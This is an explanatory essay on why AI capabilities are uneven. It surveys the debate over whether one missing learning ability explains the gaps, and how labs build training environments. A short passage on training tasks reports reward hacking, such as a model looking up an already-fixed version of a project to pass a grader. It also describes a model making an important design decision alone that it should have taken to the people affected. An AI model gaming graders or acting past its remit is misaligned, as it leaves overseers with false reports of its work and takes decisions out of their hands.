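Fable 5.2 scores 73% on Chartography, a chart benchmark, without tools and 92% with them, so tools remove 19 of the 27 missing points. On BenchCAD 2.1, a computer-aided design benchmark, they remove 8 of 25. The harness can affect scores far more than tools do. Caciolai and colleagues ran six of their seven agents in a harness called OpenClaw. The open-weight model Kimi 2.6 scored near zero in OpenClaw, but in a different harness it did better on the English tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

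Permissions can have the same effect. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A test of Fable could therefore find a weakness in hacking that the same model, under the name Mythos, doesn't have. Mollick's business plan also stopped when the model asked for permission to send records requests to local governments. In robotics, the model depends on cameras, arms and grippers, so a failure to empty a dishwasher may be due to the gripper rather than the model.

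However, a tool that closes a gap doesn't always show that the model had the ability all along. Someone who can read a chart only with special software has trouble reading charts, even if the software makes this unimportant in practice. Memory is an especially difficult case. A harness can store a model's notes and return them the next day, but the model's parameters don't change, and it has to interpret the notes again each time it reads them.

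## The view that one missing ability explains most of the gaps

A bookkeeper who joins a new firm takes notes, but within a few weeks she has learned the job and no longer needs most of them. A model that relies on notes never reaches that point. Some researchers and writers believe that this difference, or something close to it, explains most of the weaknesses that look unrelated on a list of benchmark scores. They think models do well where developers have supplied vast amounts of practice and badly elsewhere, and that a model that learned the way people do could close the gaps on its own.

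The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out one version in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). A month earlier Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, had given a related one to Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The most radical version comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he predicts that a new learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, will overtake language models altogether. The reasoning they share is roughly this:

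1. People enter new jobs with very little data about those jobs.
2. They become competent quickly anyway, and they keep what they learn.
3. Models need far more practice, and they forget what they pick up during a task unless something outside the model saves it.
4. Many weaknesses that look different are therefore symptoms of one deficit in learning.
5. Supplying the missing ability would raise many skills at once.

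Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps in broad outline. Most of the disagreement is about whether they point to a single deficit.

### Practice and learning

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, that any job requires a hundred small judgements like this every day, and that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each judgement.

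Patel also points to the training environments that AI companies buy to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel, which a whole supply chain now exists to build. He argues that this would be a waste of money if models were about to start learning on the job, and that if they aren't, human-level AI is not close. This evidence is weaker than it looks. As Patel himself grants, teaching a model to use a browser once, for all its copies, is cheaper than having each copy work it out. A company with a product to sell this year would also buy the environments even if it expected a much better learner in three years.

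Sutskever explains the unevenness with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever compares models to the first student, but with even more practice, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He told Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples is a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

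Sutskever also suspects that developers choose training environments to help their models do well on particular benchmarks. This would produce spikes in the abilities those benchmarks measure, but only if the models generalise poorly. The student with 100 hours of practice, by contrast, could have practised something else and still turned out well. Sutskever therefore regards poor generalisation as more fundamental than the choice of training environments.

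The size of the human advantage depends on when one starts counting the human's experience. The software developer Steve Newman gives the usual comparison in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours and were still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, from June 2026, objects that the teenager has had about two decades of pre-training. Byrnes accepted in reply that the comparison was uneven, but said he had been making a different point, that artificial general intelligence does not exist yet.

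Sutskever anticipated part of this objection. Evolution may well have given people a head start in vision and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He concludes that if people still learn these faster and more robustly than models do, they probably have a better general method of learning. This is a good argument against a head start in mathematics itself, but a weaker one against a head start in abilities that mathematics draws on, such as a sense of space or keeping track of objects.

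### A new bookkeeper

Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeper. The firm records courier charges as a cost of sales because an accountant chose to years ago. One supplier tends to send the same invoice twice, and the owner wants to hear about any unusually large bill before anyone pays it. None of this is in any public text. A person gets several of these things wrong in her first week, is corrected, and by the third month handles them with little thought. A model without lasting learning would start out knowing more accounting than she does, but would still make the same local mistakes in the third month.

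| Error | Would lasting learning on the job remove it? |
|---|---|
| Books courier charges wrongly after the manager corrected this last week | Yes |
| Pays a duplicate invoice from the supplier who often sends them | Yes, once it has met the problem |
| Applies the courier rule to a taxi receipt | Only if it also generalises well |
| States a guess as confidently as a fact | Partly, if someone tells it which guesses were wrong |
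| Misreads a figure on a blurred receipt | Only if more practice would help; not if the model's image input has already lost the detail |
| Cannot check whether a delivery is in the stockroom | No, it has no body or camera there |
| Cannot open the payroll system | No, it has no permission |

The taxi receipt shows why memory alone isn't enough. A model that stored every correction but applied each one too widely would get worse at some things as it learned. The firm needs a model that both remembers corrections and generalises well from them, and these may be separate problems.

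Projects on the Remote Labor Index are one-off commissions, and the agent gets the brief and the files at the start, so forgetting lessons from earlier work is an unlikely reason for it to hand in a corrupt file or half the work. The car-wash question doesn't require experience on the job either. Poor generalisation could account for all of these failures, so Sutskever's version covers more of the spiky profile than one based on retention alone. It is also harder to test, because almost any failure on an unfamiliar task can be called poor generalisation after the fact.

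### Three separate claims

People discussing the missing ability often treat three claims as one: that a single deficit exists, that a small change to present models would fix it, and that the fix would work quickly across all fields. Someone can accept one of these claims and doubt the next without contradiction, and the view's most forceful proponents disagree about them.

| | The main deficit | Would a small change to present models fix it? | Would the fix work quickly everywhere? |
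|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Learning from experience | No, it needs years of progress | No |
| Sutskever | Generalisation | He leaves this open | Each copy would still have to learn its job |
| Byrnes | A compact, brain-like learning algorithm | No, it needs a different kind of AI | Yes, once the new kind does anything impressive |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Perhaps one large innovation | He does not claim this | He expects large jumps, with smaller improvements left over |

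**One deficit.** The first column already contains several answers. Newman doubts that even sample efficiency is a single ability, and calls it a crude label for a mix of them. His examples are learning to drive, working out the rule of a visual puzzle from a couple of examples, settling into a new job and spotting the trick to a hard maths problem. It isn't obvious that one mechanism underlies them all.

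Patel expects AI companies to make significant progress by 2030 on continual learning, the deficit he cares most about, but he also expects to say then that other things are missing. Researchers used to think that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough, but models acquired a good deal of each and still couldn't do most jobs. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel writes that it isn't clear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, because developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

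Byrnes is the firmest opponent of the idea that developers could fix present models with a small change. His March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a technical reason. Suppose developers train a language model to imitate another system while that system learns by trial and error. The other system improves by changing its parameters over millions of steps. The language model's parameters are frozen once its own training ends, so it would have to reproduce all of that improvement using only its activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it processes its input.

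In the discussion under the post, Byrnes used a thought experiment to answer the objection that a model can write things down. Suppose a model is trained on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, removed. It is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read as it works. Byrnes predicts that it would fail on hard questions whose answers are not stated directly in the books. Nearly every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A network has a fixed number of layers, and Byrnes thinks they are too few for it to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, before it has to produce the next word. Its notes would be in the same unfamiliar terms, so they would not make the following word any easier. A student might need months to learn the subject from the same books, but she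 could do it because her brain would change as she read.

Another participant thought this too pessimistic. Each word a model writes passes a conclusion from its last layers back to its first, so a chain of reasoning can be much longer than the network is deep. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes replied that no explanation would be good enough for a model that had never encountered the subject. He also acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment that would test these predictions.

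Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, his argument may not matter much for the bookkeeper's job. A model already understands invoices, suppliers and cost of sales, and the firm's habits are new combinations of these ideas. A page of good notes might cover most of what she learns in three months. His argument is stronger for work that needs new concepts, such as some research. The physics results from Fable 5.2 don't refute it, because both extended techniques that physicists already had.

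Newman also doubted in August 2025 that models could learn anything really new from their context, and pointed out that they still couldn't handle ARC-AGI puzzles. That part of the case is now much weaker. Given Fable 5.2's score on ARC-AGI-3, the failure he cited has mostly gone, without any publicly known change that lets models learn permanently on the job.

Few people name a specific change that would supply the missing ability. Sutskever said that he had opinions about the principle involved but that circumstances made them hard to discuss, so readers can't assess them. His company's strategy also depends on such a principle existing. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern does propose a specific change. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he suggests training extremely large networks on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, with very large adjustments to the parameters at each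 step. He hopes that this would push a network towards solutions that generalise as people do. His proposal would keep neural networks but change how they are trained, so it is a much smaller change than the one Byrnes has in mind, although Gwern calls it a major one.

Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. He compares it with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed that this ability could be powerful, and developers have kept improving it. In December 2025 he predicted that some company would probably release something called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also expects diminishing returns. If copies of a model worked as consultants, each of the first thousand would learn a great deal, but the millionth would see little that was new.

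Some people at Anthropic were more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The way to judge such predictions is to test particular memory methods, but a method could pass those tests without improving every other ability.

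A commenter on Patel's essay argued that developers might not need a model that learns like a human. Thousands of copies of a model could collect data from their work, decide which skills they lacked and build environments to train them. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still master a new job sooner. The commenter conceded that this would fail for skills nobody can practise in parallel, such as winning a war. It sounds quite plausible for ordinary bookkeeping. The model's abilities would then become more even without anyone fixing the underlying deficit, and Patel's central observation could be correct but matter less than he thinks.

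Byrnes expects the most sudden change. He thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will be perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away. By superintelligence he means a system far better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every domain. Such a system might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency, spend a day reading about it and then understand it better than any expert. He estimated that this kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. He also thinks it would need less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022.

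Byrnes's analogy is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took very little. A critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and estimated that getting from skilled to strongly superhuman play at Go would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. The critic also argued that an early, inefficient version of the new algorithm would probably appear first and that developers could combine it with language models, so progress would be smoother than Byrnes expects. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post arguing that the long run of small algorithmic improvements to language models reflects their heavy reliance on data and computing power, a reliance that a brain-like system would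 not share. Neither side has measurements of such a system, because none exists.

Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, expects only a few more innovations, perhaps a single big one, though he says nobody knows. He compares the result to a Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that can carry out any computation a computer can. Once a machine reaches that level, extra parts may make it faster but don't enlarge the set of problems it can solve. Similarly, he thinks there may be a basically optimal design for general intelligence, given limited resources, after which only minor improvements remain. His main evidence is that recent progress came largely from one idea, training on huge, undifferentiated datasets with a lot of computing power. However, a Turing machine is universal only if one ignores limits on time and memory, and AI systems are always short of both.

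### Evidence from the brain and the genome

The human brain is the main reason to think a better learning algorithm exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, starts out in a random state, and learns to see, speak, move and reason. With the same design, people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah.

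The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to 1978, when the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all its parts perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in what they connect to. The best-known support comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory, which from the late 1980s redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the part of the brain that normally receives sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does, although their layout was less orderly. In later tests, when only the rewired pathway could detect a light, the ferrets responded to it as a light and not as a sound.

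These experiments show that what a region of cortex does depends heavily on its input. They concern the early processing of sights and sounds, so they can't show that planning or mathematics works by the same rule, or what that rule is. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are still toy models.

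In 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested that the cortex might rely on a range of elementary operations, which different regions combine in different ways. Tissue that looks much the same everywhere could therefore be doing quite different things. In 2016, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording put more weight on what the brain optimises. They suggested that its learning might be fairly general, but with many objectives that differ between regions and change as a child grows up. This is also a hypothesis, and it doesn't show that an AI system would need each of those objectives to reach the same level of ability.

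A case that Sutskever recalled in the interview illustrates why the objectives might matter. Brain damage had left a man unable to feel emotion. He remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever connects this with the value function, the part of some reinforcement learning systems that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that evolution built emotions into the human value function and that people need them to act effectively. One patient, recalled from memory in a conversation, is weak evidence. But if the story is right, a powerful learner can do well on tests and still manage its own affairs very badly, which is similar to how people describe frontier models.

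Byrnes doesn't deny any of this. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he describes the brain as combining large-scale learning, for example in the cortex, with specific evolved reflexes. He and his critics disagree about which part explains human competence. In his replies to them, he calls the cortex the "secret sauce" and says he thinks the other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them.

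Both sides also base arguments on the size of the genome. Byrnes points out that the brain's whole design has to fit into the genome, which is rather small. Newman draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He puts the genome at a few billion bits and guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has optimised. He doubts that a language model's design contains nearly that many, so he regards present designs as very crude.

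The numbers are compatible because each man compares the genome with something different. Newman puts the brain at about 100 trillion connections, or tens of thousands for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore can't list them, and most of what an adult knows must come from learning, as Byrnes says. But a learning algorithm takes far less information to describe than all those connections. One of Byrnes's critics thinks a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern language models, and 30 pages of plain text are less than a million bits. Newman's guess leaves room for a design hundreds of times that long.

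We don't know how much of that room evolution used for learning. Many of the decisions may concern cell chemistry or blood supply. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that rat brains might already contain every fundamental insight, and that much of later evolution served to supply a bigger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer. A programmer could skip all of that. On the other hand, one commenter noted that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, which suggests that the brain's algorithm consists of many separate improvements, though one of them could still account for most of the benefit.

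The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but it doesn't show that artificial networks lack the cortex's method. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge as saying that today's systems still lack the critical core of learning, while a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes his view that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Both statements can be true, because a network might already process sights and words much as the cortex does and still lack whatever lets a person keep learning from a few examples. The missing ability could depend partly on signals from outside the cortex that mark what is worth remembering, and copying the cortex more faithfully would not supply those signals.

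## The view that each gap needs its own improvement

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought it was a mistake to look for one method behind the human mind. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that no trick makes people intelligent and that intelligence comes from diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle". *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) opens with another passage by Minsky, which describes the brain as thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. According to the Academy of Achievement, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert thought this diversity was necessary because different tasks need fundamentally different mechanisms.

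Minsky's claim conflicts with Byrnes's less than it seems to, because Minsky was describing what a finished mind contains, while Byrnes is describing how the cortex learns its contents. One learning rule could build thousands of different mechanisms given the right experience. Pre-training already does something like this when it produces grammar, arithmetic and chess openings from a single objective. Minsky's claim therefore supports separate improvements only if the learning rule can't produce the missing mechanisms alone, perhaps because evolution supplied them or because the necessary experience isn't available.

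People who hold this view today mostly attribute the gaps to missing experience. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls current progress piecemeal. Models learned something about almost everything from the public web, but once companies had used most of it, they had to work on one area at a time. To improve a model's grasp of a niche in finance, researchers find or generate text about it, remove duplicates and poor writing, and paraphrase what remains. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated sites for it to practise on.

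Ng agrees with Patel and Sutskever that people generalise much more widely than models, from much less data. He suggests that people may learn continually from feedback, represent images better than models do, and use other mechanisms nobody understands yet. He accepts that a future breakthrough could make progress less piecemeal, but he doesn't think progress depends on one.

### How a laboratory closes one gap

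Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that makes training tasks for AI labs, has described this work in some detail. Its tasks are in software engineering, but similar steps would apply to the bookkeeping model that pays duplicate invoices.

Someone first has to find the failure and confirm that the model caused it. Mechanize's engineers read transcripts of many attempts. They value failures such as a model making an important design decision alone when it should have consulted the people affected, and they reject failures that the task itself causes. In one such case, the instructions told the model to push its finished work to the project's main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed the work there, so the grader, which checked only the original, gave it zero. Paying an invoice twice counts as the model's failure only if the model could have seen the first payment.

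The model then needs somewhere to practise, such as a copy of an accounting program with invented suppliers and a few hundred invoices, some repeated. Developers can instead train the model to imitate examples of good work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. One of them said that imitation is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

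Writing the scoring rule is hard, and Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time checking and repairing theirs. They combine ordinary software tests with a language model that marks the work against a rubric. The tests are reliable but require very prescriptive instructions, while the language model is more flexible but doesn't always give the same mark. A rule that checked only for duplicate payments would give full marks to a model that made no payments. Developers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking, and it was a top concern among Barber and Denain's interviewees. In coding tasks, for example, a model may look up a later version of the project in which someone has already fixed the bug.

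During training, the model makes many attempts at each task, often 64, and the training program makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing because no attempt is better than another. Developers therefore prefer tasks that the model gets right at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

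Finally, the laboratory has to run its old tests again. Training on invoices changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it might start to question ordinary bills or get worse at something unrelated. If it does, the developers adjust the mix of tasks and repeat the training.

A typical Mechanize task takes one engineer about a week. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. The environment costs extra. A copy of a website is around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

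Training on the task also costs money. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) at $15 per million tokens, or $480. If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. They conclude that spending only $100 on the task itself would waste the computing power. However, they wrote this for Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks. The $15 is also the price customers paid for Grok 4's output, which may be well above a laboratory's cost of running its own model.

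Barber and Denain also mention a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, or about 36 for each of the 14,000 entries in the European list of skills. Nobody knows how many tasks it takes to close a typical gap. If each task took an engineer a week, building 500,000 would take 10,000 engineers about a year.

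*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that people can't write enough tasks by hand and that developers need to generate them. Developers already generate coding tasks. The Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge* lists a system called SWE-Universe with about a million coding environments. Generating tasks is much easier for coding than it would be for bookkeeping, because public code often comes with its own tests.

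### Why some tasks improve first

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to remain uneven for some time. The first of several reasons she gives in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* is that some answers are easier to check than others. A program can mark a million mathematics answers overnight, but a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. Even a plan for a child's summer camps, which isn't intellectually difficult, would be hard to score automatically.

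Another reason is that some work is easier to give to a model. A code base is already text, but one of Toner's colleagues manages research grants through several awkward university websites and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call when something doesn't work. Toner also points out that some users face opponents who try to mislead the model, while a team of scientists usually doesn't. Her last reason is that some work is physical. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite fit and tries again. She doubts that a model without this kind of experience could replace the senior scientist who used to advise him, even if all the advice came by phone.

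Better learning would probably help with some of these problems more than others. A model that learned on the job might master the grants system if the university gave it access and time, but it still couldn't do work that requires hands. It might even be easier for an opponent to mislead, because it would retain the false things it learned as well as the true ones.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also considers how much harm mistakes do. A tool that writes a research report can be useful despite a few errors, but an agent that shops with someone's money has to be more reliable. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore look very unequal in practice.

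### Reed's argument about practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems that automate AI research will not quickly become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed warns readers that his claims are bombastic, but he gives one of the most detailed arguments for why developers may have to close gaps separately:

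1. Models become good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have the data that such practice requires.
3. Better sample efficiency can't help where no relevant data exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data can't fill the gap either.
5. Most skills will therefore require using models throughout the real economy.

The need for practice is the least certain of these claims. Reed points to models that could pass a bar exam but lost at noughts and crosses. He also writes that each environment comes from one engineer spending a week on one observed failure. Mechanize says that the week produces a task and that an ideal task has several sources of difficulty, which makes the work less piecemeal than Reed suggests. Pre-training also gave models many skills that nobody chose. Reed replies that he has seen no compelling evidence of similar breadth from reinforcement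 learning. Controlled transfer experiments can test whether it occurs. A reader objected that a network's ability to generalise can improve abruptly after a long period without progress, so the lack of broad generalisation so far may not show much.

Reed is more convincing about missing data. For most jobs, the training text consists of descriptions, commentary and advice rather than records of people doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Claude could write good advice about Dominion, a card game, without being very good at choosing a winning strategy. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to code as well as they do would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

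However, much of the missing data exists in private records. A ledger records what a bookkeeper did, and an email archive records much of a negotiation. Barber and Denain describe AI companies' partnerships with businesses such as Benchling, Shopify and Stripe, though they don't know exactly what those businesses contribute. Reed himself thinks the owners of such records have more power than they realise.

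Reed's claim about sample efficiency is true if there are no relevant data at all, since even a much more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. But written descriptions of a job help. A bookkeeper who has read the firm's manual will make fewer mistakes in her first week than one who hasn't, and a model that learned more from manuals would need less practice. Reed doesn't show that the available text contains almost nothing a better learner could use, as his argument requires.

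He gives two reasons for doubting simulation. One is that a laboratory can't tell whether its model is really improving. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. The AI evaluators that scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high on freelance work are further evidence.

The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody knows what customers will choose until someone offers them a choice, so the data don't exist yet and no simulator can reproduce them. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he spends weeks planning alone, only for his plans to fail minutes after other people start to play.

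This argument is strong for elections, negotiations and new products. It doesn't apply to chess or formal proofs, where fixed rules decide the result. Bookkeeping is somewhere in between, because a simulator can generate duplicate invoices but can't show which bills a particular owner will want to see.

Reed considers the objection that people also start jobs without any data about them and learn as they go. A model with the same ability could gather its own data, and nobody would have to build an environment first. Reed answers that researchers would need a diverse set of real problems to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one, and that an isolated data centre would lack such a set, which evolution had.

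This is probably the weakest part of his case. To find out whether a system learns quickly, a laboratory needs problems that are new to the system, but not necessarily ones from the wider economy. It could use unfamiliar games, invented programming languages or the records of a business that has closed. Success on these might not carry over to managing people, but a trial in a few dozen companies could test that without putting a model to work in every industry.

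Reed's conclusion is also compatible with a single algorithmic change. Suppose a new model had to spend three weeks at a firm to learn the job but needed no help from engineers. It would still have to leave the data centre, as Reed predicts. But the same learning algorithm would close the gap at every firm, which is what people who believe in one missing ability expect.

### Two models of separate skills

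As developers add parameters and data, a language model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a curve could come from many separate skills, even though its smoothness seems to count against that idea.

They assume that a model either has a skill or doesn't, that training teaches the most useful skills first, and that the frequency with which prediction needs each skill follows a power law. If $p_k$ is the share of predictions that need the $k$th most common skill, and a model has learned the first $n$ skills, then

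$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},\qquad L_n-L_\infty\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_n$ is the model's average loss, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain if it had every skill, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the skills become rarer. The second formula follows from the first because the avoidable loss comes from the skills beyond the first $n$, whose frequencies add up to roughly $n^{-\alpha}$, apart from a constant factor. Each new skill abruptly improves the few predictions that need it but barely changes the average loss.

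Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. With the $\alpha$ of 0.4 that they used, the 100th most common subtask appeared about 630 times less often than the most common one. As the networks got larger or were trained on more data, they learned one subtask after another, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. The smaller networks therefore had very spiky profiles even though all the subtasks were equally hard.

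This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, but the researchers designed the data to have it. In the Pythia family of language models, which were trained on real text, the loss on a few words dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most words it improved at several sizes, which would mean that several skills contribute to each prediction. Across the six smaller models, the overall loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. At that rate, a model would have to be about 4,000 times as large to halve the loss.

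Later work supports parts of the idea and complicates others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how loss depends on size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a study in which sorting the examples into groups revealed sudden improvements that the average had hidden. It also cites evidence that models learn the parts of a composite task before the whole, and that broad training can supply what a narrow skill depends on. Skills that depend on each other aren't fully separate, and improving one that many others need could improve them all.

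Even if skills are learned separately, a better learning algorithm would help with many of them. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network needs at least $\tau$ examples to learn a skill. The number of skills it learns from $D$ examples is then proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. With Pythia's exponent, an algorithm that needed a tenth as many examples would learn about eight times as many skills from the same data. But it would learn them in the same order, so the rarest would still be missing. So would any skill with no examples, as Reed argues. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why a larger model helps less when there isn't enough new text to train it on.

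Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, start from a limited training budget instead. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that helps some capabilities more than others. They define the share of the effort that goes to capability $i$ as

$$E_i=\frac{|\nabla C_i\cdot g|}{\sum_j|\nabla C_j\cdot g|}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which tells training how to change the parameters, and $\nabla C_i$ is the direction that improves capability $i$ fastest. A capability that does little to help predict the next word gets a small share and falls behind. Developers can add an objective for it, but with a fixed budget this leaves less for the others, unless the capabilities overlap.

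The size of the gap depends heavily on the overlap. Suppose training puts 80 units of effort into mathematics and 20 into errands. With no overlap, the gains are 80 and 20. If half of the effort on each also helps the other, the gains become 90 and 60, and the gap shrinks from 60 to 30. With complete overlap, the gap disappears. People who believe in one missing ability think a better algorithm would greatly increase the overlap, while Ng and Reed think it is currently small and that developers have to work around it.

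The paper reports no experiments, and its main theorem has a gap. According to the theorem, uneven effort guarantees uneven gains, but the paper also allows a unit of effort to produce anything from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ units of gain (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one above). If these limits are 1 and 2, a capability that receives one unit of effort and another that receives two could both gain 2 units. The guarantee holds only if every capability turns effort into gains at the same fixed rate, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. The theory does make predictions that developers could test, for example that uneven effort early in training forecasts uneven abilities later.

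### Whether the remaining problems are independent

Some people think the gaps that need separate improvements are unsolved research problems rather than thousands of job skills. One list has six: planning that breaks a task into smaller tasks, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each needs its own discovery, a single algorithmic change is unlikely to even out the models' abilities.

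But some of these items seem to describe the same thing. A system that learns a concept from three examples has to generalise from them, so data efficiency and generalisation are hard to separate. Poor generalisation could also explain much of the unreliability, if models fail mainly on unusual cases. Planning, by contrast, involves several abilities. Shu and Wei note that it depends on memory, searching through options and working out which earlier step caused a later result.

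Other gaps are easier to tell apart. Models can now work on software for days, which takes a lot of planning, without any publicly known method of lasting learning. Video is difficult partly because it has no natural equivalent of words, and a better memory wouldn't provide one. The list might therefore contain only three or four separate problems, but to find out, researchers would have to improve one ability and see which others improve with it.

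### Piecemeal progress can be fast

Ng expects piecemeal improvements to keep driving rapid progress, but also expects many more years of hard work. Toner likewise says AI could be very disruptive in the short run while remaining uneven. Both disagree with people who take unevenness as a sign that not much will happen.

One reason is that a single weakness can hold back a whole system. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term borrowed from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Suppose a job has five independent stages, and a model gets four of them right 95% of the time and the last one 20% of the time. It will finish the job correctly 16% of the time. Raising the last stage to 95% increases this to 77%, although the model's other abilities haven't changed. A sudden jump in usefulness is therefore poor evidence that a model has become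 more intelligent in general.

AI systems may also do much of the separate work themselves. Mechanize already automates part of task creation. In May 2025, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) cited Google's use of Gemini to speed up model training by 1%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

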